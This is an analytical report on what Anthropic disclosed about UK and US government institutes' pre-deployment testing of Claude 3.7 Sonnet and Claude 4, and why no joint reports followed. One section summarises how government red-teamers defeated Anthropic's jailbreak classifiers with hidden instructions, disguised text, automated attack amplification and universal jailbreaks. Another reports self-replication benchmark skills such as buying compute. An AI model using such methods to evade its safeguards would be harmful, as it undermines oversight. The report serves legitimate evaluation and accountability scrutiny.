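Both statements could be accurate. The statement about a complete assessment appears in the chapter on CBRN weapons, while the capabilities report also covers cyber attacks and the automation of AI research, so Anthropic might have given the institutes everything on weapons and removed commercially valuable details about its research methods. It might equally have used "complete" loosely, to mean that partners saw much more than the public did. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card mentions "a copy" of the report but doesn't say whether Anthropic had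 redacted anything.

Anthropic later had opportunities to update this account. The changelog in the September 2025 version of its *System Card* (2025) lists two sets of changes. On 16 July, the company added a footnote and corrected minor formatting errors. On 2 September, it corrected the figures for a coding evaluation called Claude Code Impossible Tasks.

The passages on third-party assessments, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and the sharing of CBRN results are identical in the May and September versions. Both versions say the institutes "will also receive" the capabilities report. The September version also keeps the name "US AI Safety Institute", although Anthropic used the institute's new name, CAISI, in a post published ten days after the second correction. Most likely nobody revised the sentence about the report, so its future tense is not evidence that Anthropic still had not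 delivered the report by September, and the September version does not confirm that the institutes ever received it.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Anthropic's clearest admission that it depended on the institutes concerns chemical weapons. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card says that Anthropic did not run specific evaluations of chemical risk because it prioritized biology. It also says that Anthropic had some protections against chemical misuse and used "chemical risk analysis" by the institutes to inform its views. The passage in the Claude 4 card is nearly the same. Both cards also say that Anthropic worked with partners on all CBRN risks and relied on them for assessments of chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

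The institutes' tests for biology and cyber attacks supplemented a large programme of Anthropic's own. For chemical weapons, the institutes' analysis is the only one Anthropic mentions. The ASL-3 threshold covers all four kinds of weapon, so when Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from it, the chemical part of that conclusion had to depend largely on work that the company did not describe.

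The same gap affects the Claude 4 models. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, so Anthropic had to be satisfied that the model would not significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical weapon. The company had already decided to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4, but it also ruled out the need for ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. The tests it lists for this purpose are all biological. They include questions on engineering harmless organisms, computational tasks with pathogens, and two days of conversations between the model and an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity. The card does not identify any test of whether Opus 4 could help a state develop chemical weapons.

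The phrase "chemical risk analysis" is ambiguous. The institutes may have asked each new Claude model about chemical weapons, or they may have given Anthropic a broader study of how AI could help people make such weapons, with no scores for a particular model. Anthropic used nearly the same wording in February and May, which suggests that it was describing a standing arrangement. The institutes' 2024 reports don't show what such an analysis would look like. The November report covers chemical weapons only in its safeguard tests, which did not measure how much a chemist or a novice would gain from the model's answers.

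Anthropic was more open about the limits of its information on nuclear weapons. It said in both cards that it did not run its own evaluations of nuclear and radiological risk. Instead, since February 2024, it had had a formal partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA evaluates Anthropic's models, and the results guide the safety measures the two organizations develop together.

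Anthropic said that it did not publish these results. It also explained that NNSA shared "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic therefore did not have the material to publish a full account, even if it had wanted to.

The partnership later produced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, which Anthropic announced it had deployed to help detect nuclear misuse of Claude. In another account of the work, Anthropic presented the combination of government knowledge and industry engineering as a model for other areas of national security. Both announcements concern a safeguard, so they do not show how a particular Claude model performed in NNSA's tests.

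The nuclear passages share a weakness with the chemical ones, since neither card states that NNSA tested the model in question. But they do disclose that results exist, that Anthropic does not publish them, and why even the company sees only a summary. By contrast, neither card states whether Anthropic or the institutes intended to publish the results of the institutes' tests, or explains why Anthropic left them out.

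### What Anthropic left out of both cards

Neither card contains the following information about the institutes' tests:

- when the tests took place and how long the institutes had access
- which snapshot of the model they received
- whether they could use a helpful-only model
- what tasks they set and how the model scored
- what the testers concluded
- whether they tested the safeguards as well as the model's capabilities

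In their 2024 report on the upgraded Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI described most of their tasks, scores and safeguard tests in detail, although they too did not say how long they had access. A system card has a different purpose and isn't expected to reproduce a report of that length, so Anthropic's treatment of its other outside testers is a fairer standard.

The Claude 4 system card has about half a page on Deloitte's work on Opus 4. Anthropic reported that Deloitte's experts probed various scenarios over three days, using both helpful-only and standard versions of the model, and wrote a detailed report on whether releasing it without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Anthropic also summarised their findings. It reported that the expert who assessed the risk at ASL-4 tested several helpful-only snapshots over two days, and judged that Opus 4 could provide some help in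 at least one place but was about as capable as a helpful-only snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These descriptions are short and contain nothing that would help someone build a weapon. They show that Anthropic could give the basic facts of an outside test in a few sentences, even on a very sensitive subject. It did this for a contractor and an unnamed individual but not for two governments.

The missing dates are a problem because models change during training. The only clue in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card is the name "U.K. AI Security Institute", which UK AISI adopted on 14 February 2025. The name helps date the wording of the passage, but the tests could have taken place earlier.

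Anthropic disclosed which model versions it used in its own testing. It did not repeat the weapons-planning trials on the final version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it checked that this version's scores on the automated tests fell within the range of the snapshot that participants had used. For Sonnet 4, it disclosed that participants had used an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable", and said it did not expect further testing to change its decision. The cards give no comparable information about the institutes' testing. If the institutes tested an early snapshot of Opus 4, readers cannot tell how much it differed from the released model.

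Anthropic also disclosed that it used helpful-only models, where available, in its own CBRN tests. If the institutes had only the standard version, refusals might account for some of the low scores in their tests.

The lack of government scores also prevents readers from checking Anthropic's own results against them. In US AISI's two rounds of tests in 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 and then 14 of the 40 Cybench challenges. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic reported 14 of 34 for the same model. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Anthropic left out six of the challenges, but they are close enough to suggest that neither tester made a serious mistake. Anthropic reported 15 of 34 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22 of 39 for each of the Claude 4 models, but the cards include no government figures to compare with these.

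Readers can also see when an assessment changes if its scores are published. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had increased participants' scores by a factor of about 2.1 in the weapons-planning trials. In May, it reported an uplift of 1.53 for the same model because Deloitte had updated its grading scheme. In the first card, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts did. In the second, it reported 18. It warned in both cards that human grading made this test variable. The revisions are modest, but they show how much a result can depend on the grader. If the institutes revised their results in the same way, readers of the cards could not tell.

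Anthropic wrote in both cards that it documents "all evaluation results and risk assessments to maintain transparency". This wording does not commit it to publishing them. Anthropic says it keeps its most sensitive CBRN findings in internal files and shares them only with selected partners.

The omission of safeguard testing turned out to matter. The Claude 4 card described the institutes' assessments as focused on catastrophic risks in three domains, which sounds like a study of the model's capabilities. The nearest it came to mentioning government testing of safeguards was a remark that continued collaboration with outside experts and "government partners" would help validate Anthropic's security measures, which most readers would have taken as a plan for the future.

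Four months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gave a fuller account. It said that both institutes had tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreak attempts, "on models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 prior to deployment". Anthropic said it had also given the testers helpful-only models and internal reports on its safeguards, but not which of these they had for Opus 4. The institutes had therefore done work before the release of Opus 4 that Anthropic did not mention in the card, even though that work bore directly on the ASL-3 protections it was introducing with that model.

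## Where else to look for the institutes' results on these models

In a September 2025 post, Anthropic disclosed work by the institutes that the Claude 4 card had left out. Other results may be similarly scattered, so the lack of a joint report doesn't prove that the institutes published nothing. Readers can check the institutes' publication lists, their reports on other models, and officials' statements to the public and Parliament.

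### The publication lists

As of 25 November 2026, the latest post on the UK AI Security Institute's list was dated 26 October 2026, and none of the titles mentioned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4. After the two joint reports of late 2024, the next entry to name a Claude model is a post on misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended) from 26 November 2025, six months after the release of Opus 4. It covers Opus 4's immediate successor, Opus 4.1, as well as Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

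The AI Security Institute also sorts its posts by subject. On 12 November 2026, its red team page had the misalignment post but nothing devoted to the three earlier models. The joint reports are among the institute's organisational posts, and as of 23 March 2026 the report on o1 was still the latest joint report there.

As of 4 June 2026, the US agency NIST's list of updates from its AI institute included both joint reports but no entry for any of the three Claude models. Anything NIST posted later would need a separate check. A search also needs to cover changes in the institute's name, since by October 2026 Anthropic (2026) was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

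A list of titles can still miss results, because a title usually names a study's main subject but not the models used for comparison. NIST published scores for Opus 4 in December 2025 on a page about a Chinese model, and that page does not appear to be on its list. UK AISI's posts could also contain scores for the Claude models. Good places to look are its 2026 comparison of seven language models on simulated multi-step cyber attacks and its measurement of how far open models trailed closed ones through most of 2025. The lists therefore support only the claim that neither institute had published a report devoted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 by the dates given.

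### Flaws in the safeguards of Opus 4

In its September 2025 post, Anthropic described how government testers attacked early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. These findings about safeguards are the closest public findings to pre-deployment results.

Anthropic gave the testers models with different levels of protection, from none to the full set. They could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past stronger and stronger defences. They also saw the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. An ordinary attacker would have had neither this information nor Anthropic's notes on the design of the safeguards and their known weaknesses.

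The testers got past the classifiers by using hidden instructions, disguising harmful text, and building an automated system that turned a weak attack into a strong one. Some attacks were universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness.

The post is much more informative than the Claude 4 card and is good evidence that the institutes' work had practical effects. But unlike the institutes' November 2024 report, it gives no success rates for the attacks. It also doesn't give the total number of flaws or an estimate of how long the testers needed to find one.

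The post also does not link any particular flaw to Opus 4. Anthropic referred to tests on several models and to weaknesses found "both before and after deployment", so the institutes might have found a given flaw before Opus 4's release in May, during work on Opus 4.1, or after the models were released. Anthropic did not say which institute found which flaw, and the post does not mention Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Sonnet 4.

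In December, UK AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the institute's biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks. He gave one figure for both companies, so Anthropic's share is unknown.

### Opus 4 as a yardstick for Chinese models

CAISI published scores for Opus 4, but only as a reference point for evaluating Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compares three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones: Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies.

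Most figures in NIST's summary combine the American models or report only the best one. For example, when CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The 8% is not specific to Opus 4, and if it is a simple average of all four American models, Opus 4's own rate could be anywhere from 0% to 32%.

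NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published on 12 December 2025, gives individual scores. Kimi K2 Thinking is a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table below shows the percentage of tasks solved by Opus 4 and three of the other models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Opus 4 | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 66.7 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
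| Cybench | Cyber | 46.9 | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 66.7 | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Science and general knowledge | 90.2 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Science and general knowledge | 83.8 | 87.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Science and general knowledge | 78.8 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 82.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 66.7 | 91.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

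Opus 4 was strongest in cyber and software tasks, where it beat both Chinese models on all three benchmarks and narrowly led GPT-5 on two. It came last of the four in mathematics. NIST referred readers to the DeepSeek evaluation for its methods, so CAISI may have reused scores from the autumn instead of testing Opus 4 again.

CAISI's Cybench score may not be comparable with Anthropic's. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 challenges, or 56%, against CAISI's 46.9%. CAISI's figure doesn't match a whole number of challenges out of either 39 or 40, so it may be an average over repeated attempts, which would normally be lower than the share of challenges a model solves at least once. CAISI may also have used a different selection of tasks. The gap is therefore not evidence that Anthropic overstated its result.

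On its page, NIST identified the model only as "Opus 4" and didn't specify the snapshot, how much reasoning the model could do before answering, or whether safeguards were active. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST listed a reasoning level for each model and used Opus 4.6 as its Claude reference model.

### Why these scores cannot replace the missing report

Readers who want to know how well the public version of Opus 4 performs may learn more from a test of that version than from a test of an earlier snapshot. A pre-deployment report would instead show what the governments had found and told Anthropic while it was still deciding on safeguards. CAISI's comparison was finished months after that decision, since it included GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

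Differences in agent software make it hard to infer an earlier result from a later score. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which UK AISI spent two weeks improving the agent it used for one leading model in cyber tests, and the model's success rate on a development set rose by nearly ten percentage points. UK AISI's best agent also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that an unoptimised agent needed. The shift in MLAgentBench scores between the two joint reports of 2024 also suggests that agent software affects scores.

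Refusals can also lower a score, and NIST does not say that CAISI used a helpful-only model for the comparison with DeepSeek. The published scores may therefore understate what Opus 4 could do for someone who removed or bypassed its safeguards.

The test's purpose affects what it covers. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and in NIST's announcement the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI could make this comparison fairly without finding the upper limit of Opus 4's dangerous capabilities. None of the eight benchmarks in the December table measures how much a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, which was the main issue in Anthropic's choice of ASL-3.

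### The Trends Report and RepliBench

UK AISI's largest release of test results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, names even fewer models. It draws on two years of work and more than 30 systems, and focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025, including all three Claude models. However, the institute stated that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The report's charts mostly show the best score any model had achieved by a given date.

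The report confirms that UK AISI had detailed results on the subjects Anthropic listed in its cards. The institute ran each task ten times for each model unless it noted otherwise. The best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from less than 9% in late 2023. In 2025, UK AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. By mid-2025, the best models completed over 40% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour.

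These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36% at apprentice level was a Pass@10 score, while the new figure is an average. The definition of the level also seems to have changed. In November 2024 it meant one to three years of professional experience, but the Trends Report in one place gives less than one year.

The biology results revealed more that was new, because UK AISI had withheld its findings in this area from both joint reports. It now disclosed that the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts with PhDs on a private set of open-ended questions. Novices who used frontier models also had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering viruses, compared with novices who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably at the 95% level). This finding bears directly on the danger that Anthropic's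 ASL-3 threshold is meant to capture, but UK AISI did not state in the report whether the novices used a Claude model.

The safeguard results can't be reliably linked to Claude either. UK AISI tested two unnamed leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for a universal jailbreak that would produce answers to requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find one for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The report mentions Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as one of the new defences behind such progress, and Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections with Opus 4 in May 2025. But the report also credits a technique used by OpenAI, so the second system could belong to either company or to another one.

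UK AISI wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks for "every single system we've tested to date". If the institute tested Opus 4's safeguards, as Anthropic says, it must have broken at least one version of them. That version may have been an early one that Anthropic later repaired, and there is no way to tell how much effort the attack took. This reasoning does not extend to Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Sonnet 4, because Anthropic has not said that UK AISI tested their safeguards.

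The Trends Report also contains results from RepliBench, UK AISI's benchmark of skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two frontier models had exceeded 60% on the same 11. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

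Again, the report names none of them. The original RepliBench paper is a better place to look for a score on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since UK AISI announced it in spring 2025, about two months after that model's release. The paper came out too early to cover the finished Claude 4 models. A score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be useful evidence of how well the model can act autonomously, but it would be a pre-deployment result only if the institute ran the test before the model's release on 24 February.

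UK AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies", which is why so little had appeared before. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls the report the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are evolving.

### Who besides Anthropic confirms the tests

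Only Anthropic's own statements support the claim that the institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release. No known statement by either institute names the model as one it tested before deployment.

The evidence for Opus 4 is slightly better. After Anthropic published its September 2025 post, UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the company had provided in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details. Twelve days later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) said that CAISI's research and evaluations with UK AISI had led to concrete security improvements. Neither institute named a model, but both referred readers to Anthropic's post, which names Opus 4.

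This is an indirect endorsement of Anthropic's account of the safeguard tests, since the institutes would probably not have directed readers to a post that misdescribed their work. But it doesn't cover the tests of CBRN, cyber attack and autonomy capabilities described in the Claude 4 card, because Anthropic's post is about safeguards.

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a copy of the parliamentary record, includes two British government answers about UK AISI's testing, neither of which names a Claude model. In one, from October 2025, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that the institute evaluates models before and after deployment, in voluntary collaboration with developers. In the other, the government named Anthropic among the companies whose models the institute had tested and said that the institute's findings led to changes before deployment.

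A member of Parliament later asked whether UK AISI had received pre-deployment access to the latest models from Anthropic and three other companies. Narayan replied on 14 January 2026, declining to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or could access. He cited commercial and security sensitivities, and added that the institute aims to publish results where possible. His reply appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

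The government has not always kept to that position. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Ministers can therefore confirm testing of a named Claude model when they choose to, but no such confirmation for the 2025 models, or reply to a freedom-of-information request about them, has come to light.

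In May 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to the Commerce Department. That total does not show which Claude models CAISI tested.

Citing the Financial Times, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported in September 2026 that this was the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. The claim can't be literally true, since it would mean that the institute had tested every earlier model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and even Sonnet 4, and Anthropic released its first Claude models before UK AISI existed. As indirect evidence, the report fits Anthropic's account of the 2025 tests, but it doesn't independently establish that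 they took place.

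## Why no joint report may have followed

As far as is publicly known, neither the two institutes nor Anthropic have explained why no joint report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4 followed the two of late 2024. The closest thing to an official reason comes from a January 2026 answer, recorded by Parallel Parliament, in which the minister Kanishka Narayan cited "commercial and security sensitivities". But he was stating a general policy on naming models, not explaining a decision about two Claude models the previous spring. Any explanation is therefore a hypothesis, and one way to judge it is to look for other evidence that would be expected if it were true.

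The institutes never promised a report on every model, so they may never have decided against one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 4. In its web summary of the tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024, US AISI announced plans to expand the work "in further exercises", which meant more testing but not necessarily more reports. Most of UK AISI's tests did not lead to a joint report. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* puts the total at 16 as of late 2024, and by October 2025 the government put it at more than 30, according to Parallel Parliament. The institutes had issued two joint reports by then, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

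### What changed in 2025

The institutes published their 2024 reports 28 and 13 days after the models' releases. On the same schedule, a report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have come out between 9 and 24 March 2025, and one on Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May, between 4 and 19 June. Both institutes went through political changes shortly before or during those weeks.

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, five weeks before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. US AISI existed because of an executive order by his predecessor. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the institute changed significantly at the start of Trump's term. It kept testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

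In Britain, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced UK AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, ten days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the name reflects a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, and that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's remarks with US vice president JD Vance's warning in Paris days earlier against being too risk-averse about AI.

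The same press release announced a partnership between the British government and Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that the company would keep working closely with UK AISI on evaluating models. There was no public sign of a dispute that might have led the institute to lose its access or its permission to publish.

Kyle set out the institute's mission again on 24 February, the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would build evidence to help policymakers. He had told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In a written statement to Parliament headed AI Security Institute, he added that the government would share the research with Britain's allies. He described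 research meant mostly for readers inside governments, and did not mention publishing results on individual models in either document.

The US government renamed its institute CAISI on 3 June 2025, twelve days after the release of Opus 4. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. But CAISI kept much of the old institute's work, including plans to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess rival countries' AI systems, which was a new task. The statement does not cover the publication of results, so it leaves open whether the joint reports would continue.

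Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed the more favourable view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Both can be partly right, since an institute can keep testing for the same dangers while telling the public less about them.

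### OpenAI's and Google's models

No joint reports on competitors' models from 2025 have come to light either, which suggests that the reason did not lie with Anthropic alone. In an article written after the British institute was renamed, the business magazine Raconteur found published performance tests for only two popular models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Developer | Agreement with the US institute | Evidence of government testing or access in 2025 | Joint report on a 2025 model |
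|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Both institutes, according to its system cards | None found |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | UK AISI tested biological safeguards; CAISI reported security work | None found |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | UK AISI had Gemini 3 before release, according to a member of Parliament | None found |

OpenAI is the better comparison because it signed its agreement with US AISI at the same time as Anthropic, and one of the two joint reports of 2024 was about its model. In 2025 it worked with both institutes on security. If Anthropic had refused permission while OpenAI kept granting it, a joint report on an OpenAI model would probably have appeared.

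The evidence on Google is thinner. The member of Parliament who questioned Narayan treated it as fact that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access to Gemini 3 before its release, and the minister neither confirmed nor disputed this. In the US, MeriTalk did not report CAISI's testing agreement with the company until May 2026. If CAISI had no agreement with the company in 2025, a joint report on a Google model was unlikely whatever the publication policy.

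The comparison therefore rests mainly on one competitor. It makes a reason specific to Anthropic less likely, though the institutes could have had different reasons for staying silent about each company.

### New priorities in Washington

The new administration may have lost interest in publishing tests of American models. That would explain why joint reports stopped for all American companies at about the same time and why the US institute put its effort into other publications. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish the results, and CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking before the end of the year.

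The renaming came too late to explain the lack of a report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have been due by late March on the 2024 schedule. The change of president came early enough, but the new administration did not disown the earlier work. NIST kept the summary of the November 2024 report online and updated the page on 20 March 2025, in the middle of the period when a report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have appeared.

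The first report of a direct order not to publish came in June 2026, a year after the release of Opus 4. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources. Officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. If CAISI had to be told to stop in 2026, it had presumably been free to publish some evaluations until then, so the story is poor evidence of a general ban in 2025.

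The pause did not end all joint publication either. In July 2026 the institutes released a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which CAISI (2026) published on NIST's website. Evidently, they could still agree on a public text when the model was Chinese. The published summaries do not explain the difference, but it fits the priorities in the Action Plan.

Relations between the Trump administration and Anthropic later became openly hostile. According to Gizmodo, the government designated the company a supply chain risk in 2026, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In April of that year, the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher, Collin Burns, four days after he became head of CAISI. These events are weak evidence of a quarrel in 2025, because CAISI was still publicly praising its work with Anthropic in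 September of that year. Hostility to Anthropic would also not explain why OpenAI's models got no joint report.

American priorities do not explain why UK AISI didn't publish its own results. No known US rule prevented it from publishing them alone. It might have held back to avoid embarrassing its American partner, but there is no evidence of this.

### National security

Some results are dangerous to publish because a detailed account of where a model helps with a biological weapon could guide someone who wants to build one. UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both joint reports. In its post on the lessons of its first year, it said it was still working out how to disclose findings with national-security implications, even to the model's developer.

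The sensitivity of some results is a good reason to leave out parts of a report, but a weaker reason to publish no report. US AISI had relied on public benchmarks in 2024, and the institutes had published cyber and software scores without the British biology results. CAISI later released Opus 4's scores on two cyber benchmarks, so it did not regard every cyber result for the model as too sensitive to publish.

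The institutes may have become more cautious as models improved. That could help to explain the lack of a joint report on Opus 4, for which Anthropic adopted its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but it is a weaker explanation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic kept at ASL-2. Much of the evidence for greater secrecy also comes from later. The Commerce Department's June 2025 statement referred to unclassified evaluations. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported in 2026 that CAISI's new agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.

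### The companies' consent

The institutes test unreleased models with the companies' permission, and a company may want a say in what becomes public. UK AISI treats the information it receives as commercially sensitive, and Narayan mentioned both commercial and security concerns in a 2026 answer.

The institutes' published evaluations of Chinese models fit this explanation as well as they fit a change in American priorities. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI let others download their models' weights, so a government can test those models without a confidential agreement. CAISI published evaluations of models it could get without permission, while joint reports stopped for models that required permission. This pattern alone does not show which reason mattered more.

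If consent were the only obstacle, however, it would probably vary between companies, and the institutes would probably have published something on the most willing developer. Anthropic also did not object to all publication. UK AISI's November 2025 misalignment post covered a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, which the institute could hardly have discussed against the company's wishes. Anthropic might still have objected to publishing a full set of capability scores, which competitors and customers would read more closely.

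The terms may also have changed. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Its article does not make clear when this happened or whether the new terms covered publication. A clause requiring the company's approval to publish, or reserving results for the government, would help explain the lack of a joint report, but nobody has shown that either exists.

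### Time, money and private tests

A joint report takes work. In 2024 the institutes had to run separate tests, compare their methods and agree on a text, and they described their time and resources as limited. The US institute had less to spare. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times that, with more than three times the staff. These figures are from a year later, so they don't show how stretched the American team was in spring 2025. Staff losses at NIST in 2025 may have made things worse, but it is unclear how much they affected the people who tested models.

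UK AISI had prepared for short deadlines. Its post on early lessons described a practice of "preregistration", in which staff design and approve the experiments and draft the form of the report before they start work on a new model. This leaves them less to do once access begins. The institute was drafting reports for its own use and for developers. A public report would have needed further checks, but most of the writing could have built on existing material.

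If a lack of resources had been the deciding factor, one might expect the institutes to have published shorter or later reports. They published none, and by September 2025 CAISI had the resources for its large DeepSeek evaluation. Limited resources could make the institutes choose between publications, but their choice would still reflect what they or their governments most wanted to publish.

The need to keep private test questions out of training data is an even weaker explanation for the lack of a joint report. Testers can publish scores without the questions, as UK AISI did in 2024 alongside short descriptions of some tasks. US AISI's results on public benchmarks did not need this protection.

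### A preference for pooled results

UK AISI often publishes combined findings from many models without naming them, and did so before it was renamed. In May 2024, according to AI Security Institute, it released headline results from tests of publicly available models in four areas. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted at the time that the institute would not reveal which models or companies it had tested. That month, the institute's chair promised to say more about pre-deployment testing "in due course".

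The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 followed the same approach on a much larger scale. The UK government announced that it would become a regular publication, and said in a factsheet that the report aimed to build trust and openness and give government, industry and researchers a shared body of evidence. A pooled report can serve those aims without exposing any one company, and it can draw on the institute's unpublished results. A later AI Security Institute post on open models also uses such results, comparing new scores with those from internal tests in 2025.

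This fits the British record better than any other explanation. UK AISI evidently kept results from 2025 and released some of them in a form that hid which model had earned which score. That does not fully explain why it pooled the results. The institute may have preferred to do so because companies disliked being named, because trends are more useful to ministers than single scores, or because one large report takes less work than a dozen small ones.

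Pooling was not a strict rule either. UK AISI named models in the two joint reports and in its November 2025 misalignment post, and in 2026 it independently published several reports on named models. Its staff seem to have decided case by case, and their reasons for leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 are not public.

### Unwelcome results

A more suspicious reader might think the institutes found something embarrassing to Anthropic, which had just released the models, or to the British government, which had just announced a partnership with the company.

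The institutes' earlier conduct gives some reason to doubt that an unfavourable finding about safeguards would have ruled out publication. Their first joint report included the finding that known jailbreaks could defeat the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, and Anthropic later disclosed that government testers had broken early versions of its classifiers.

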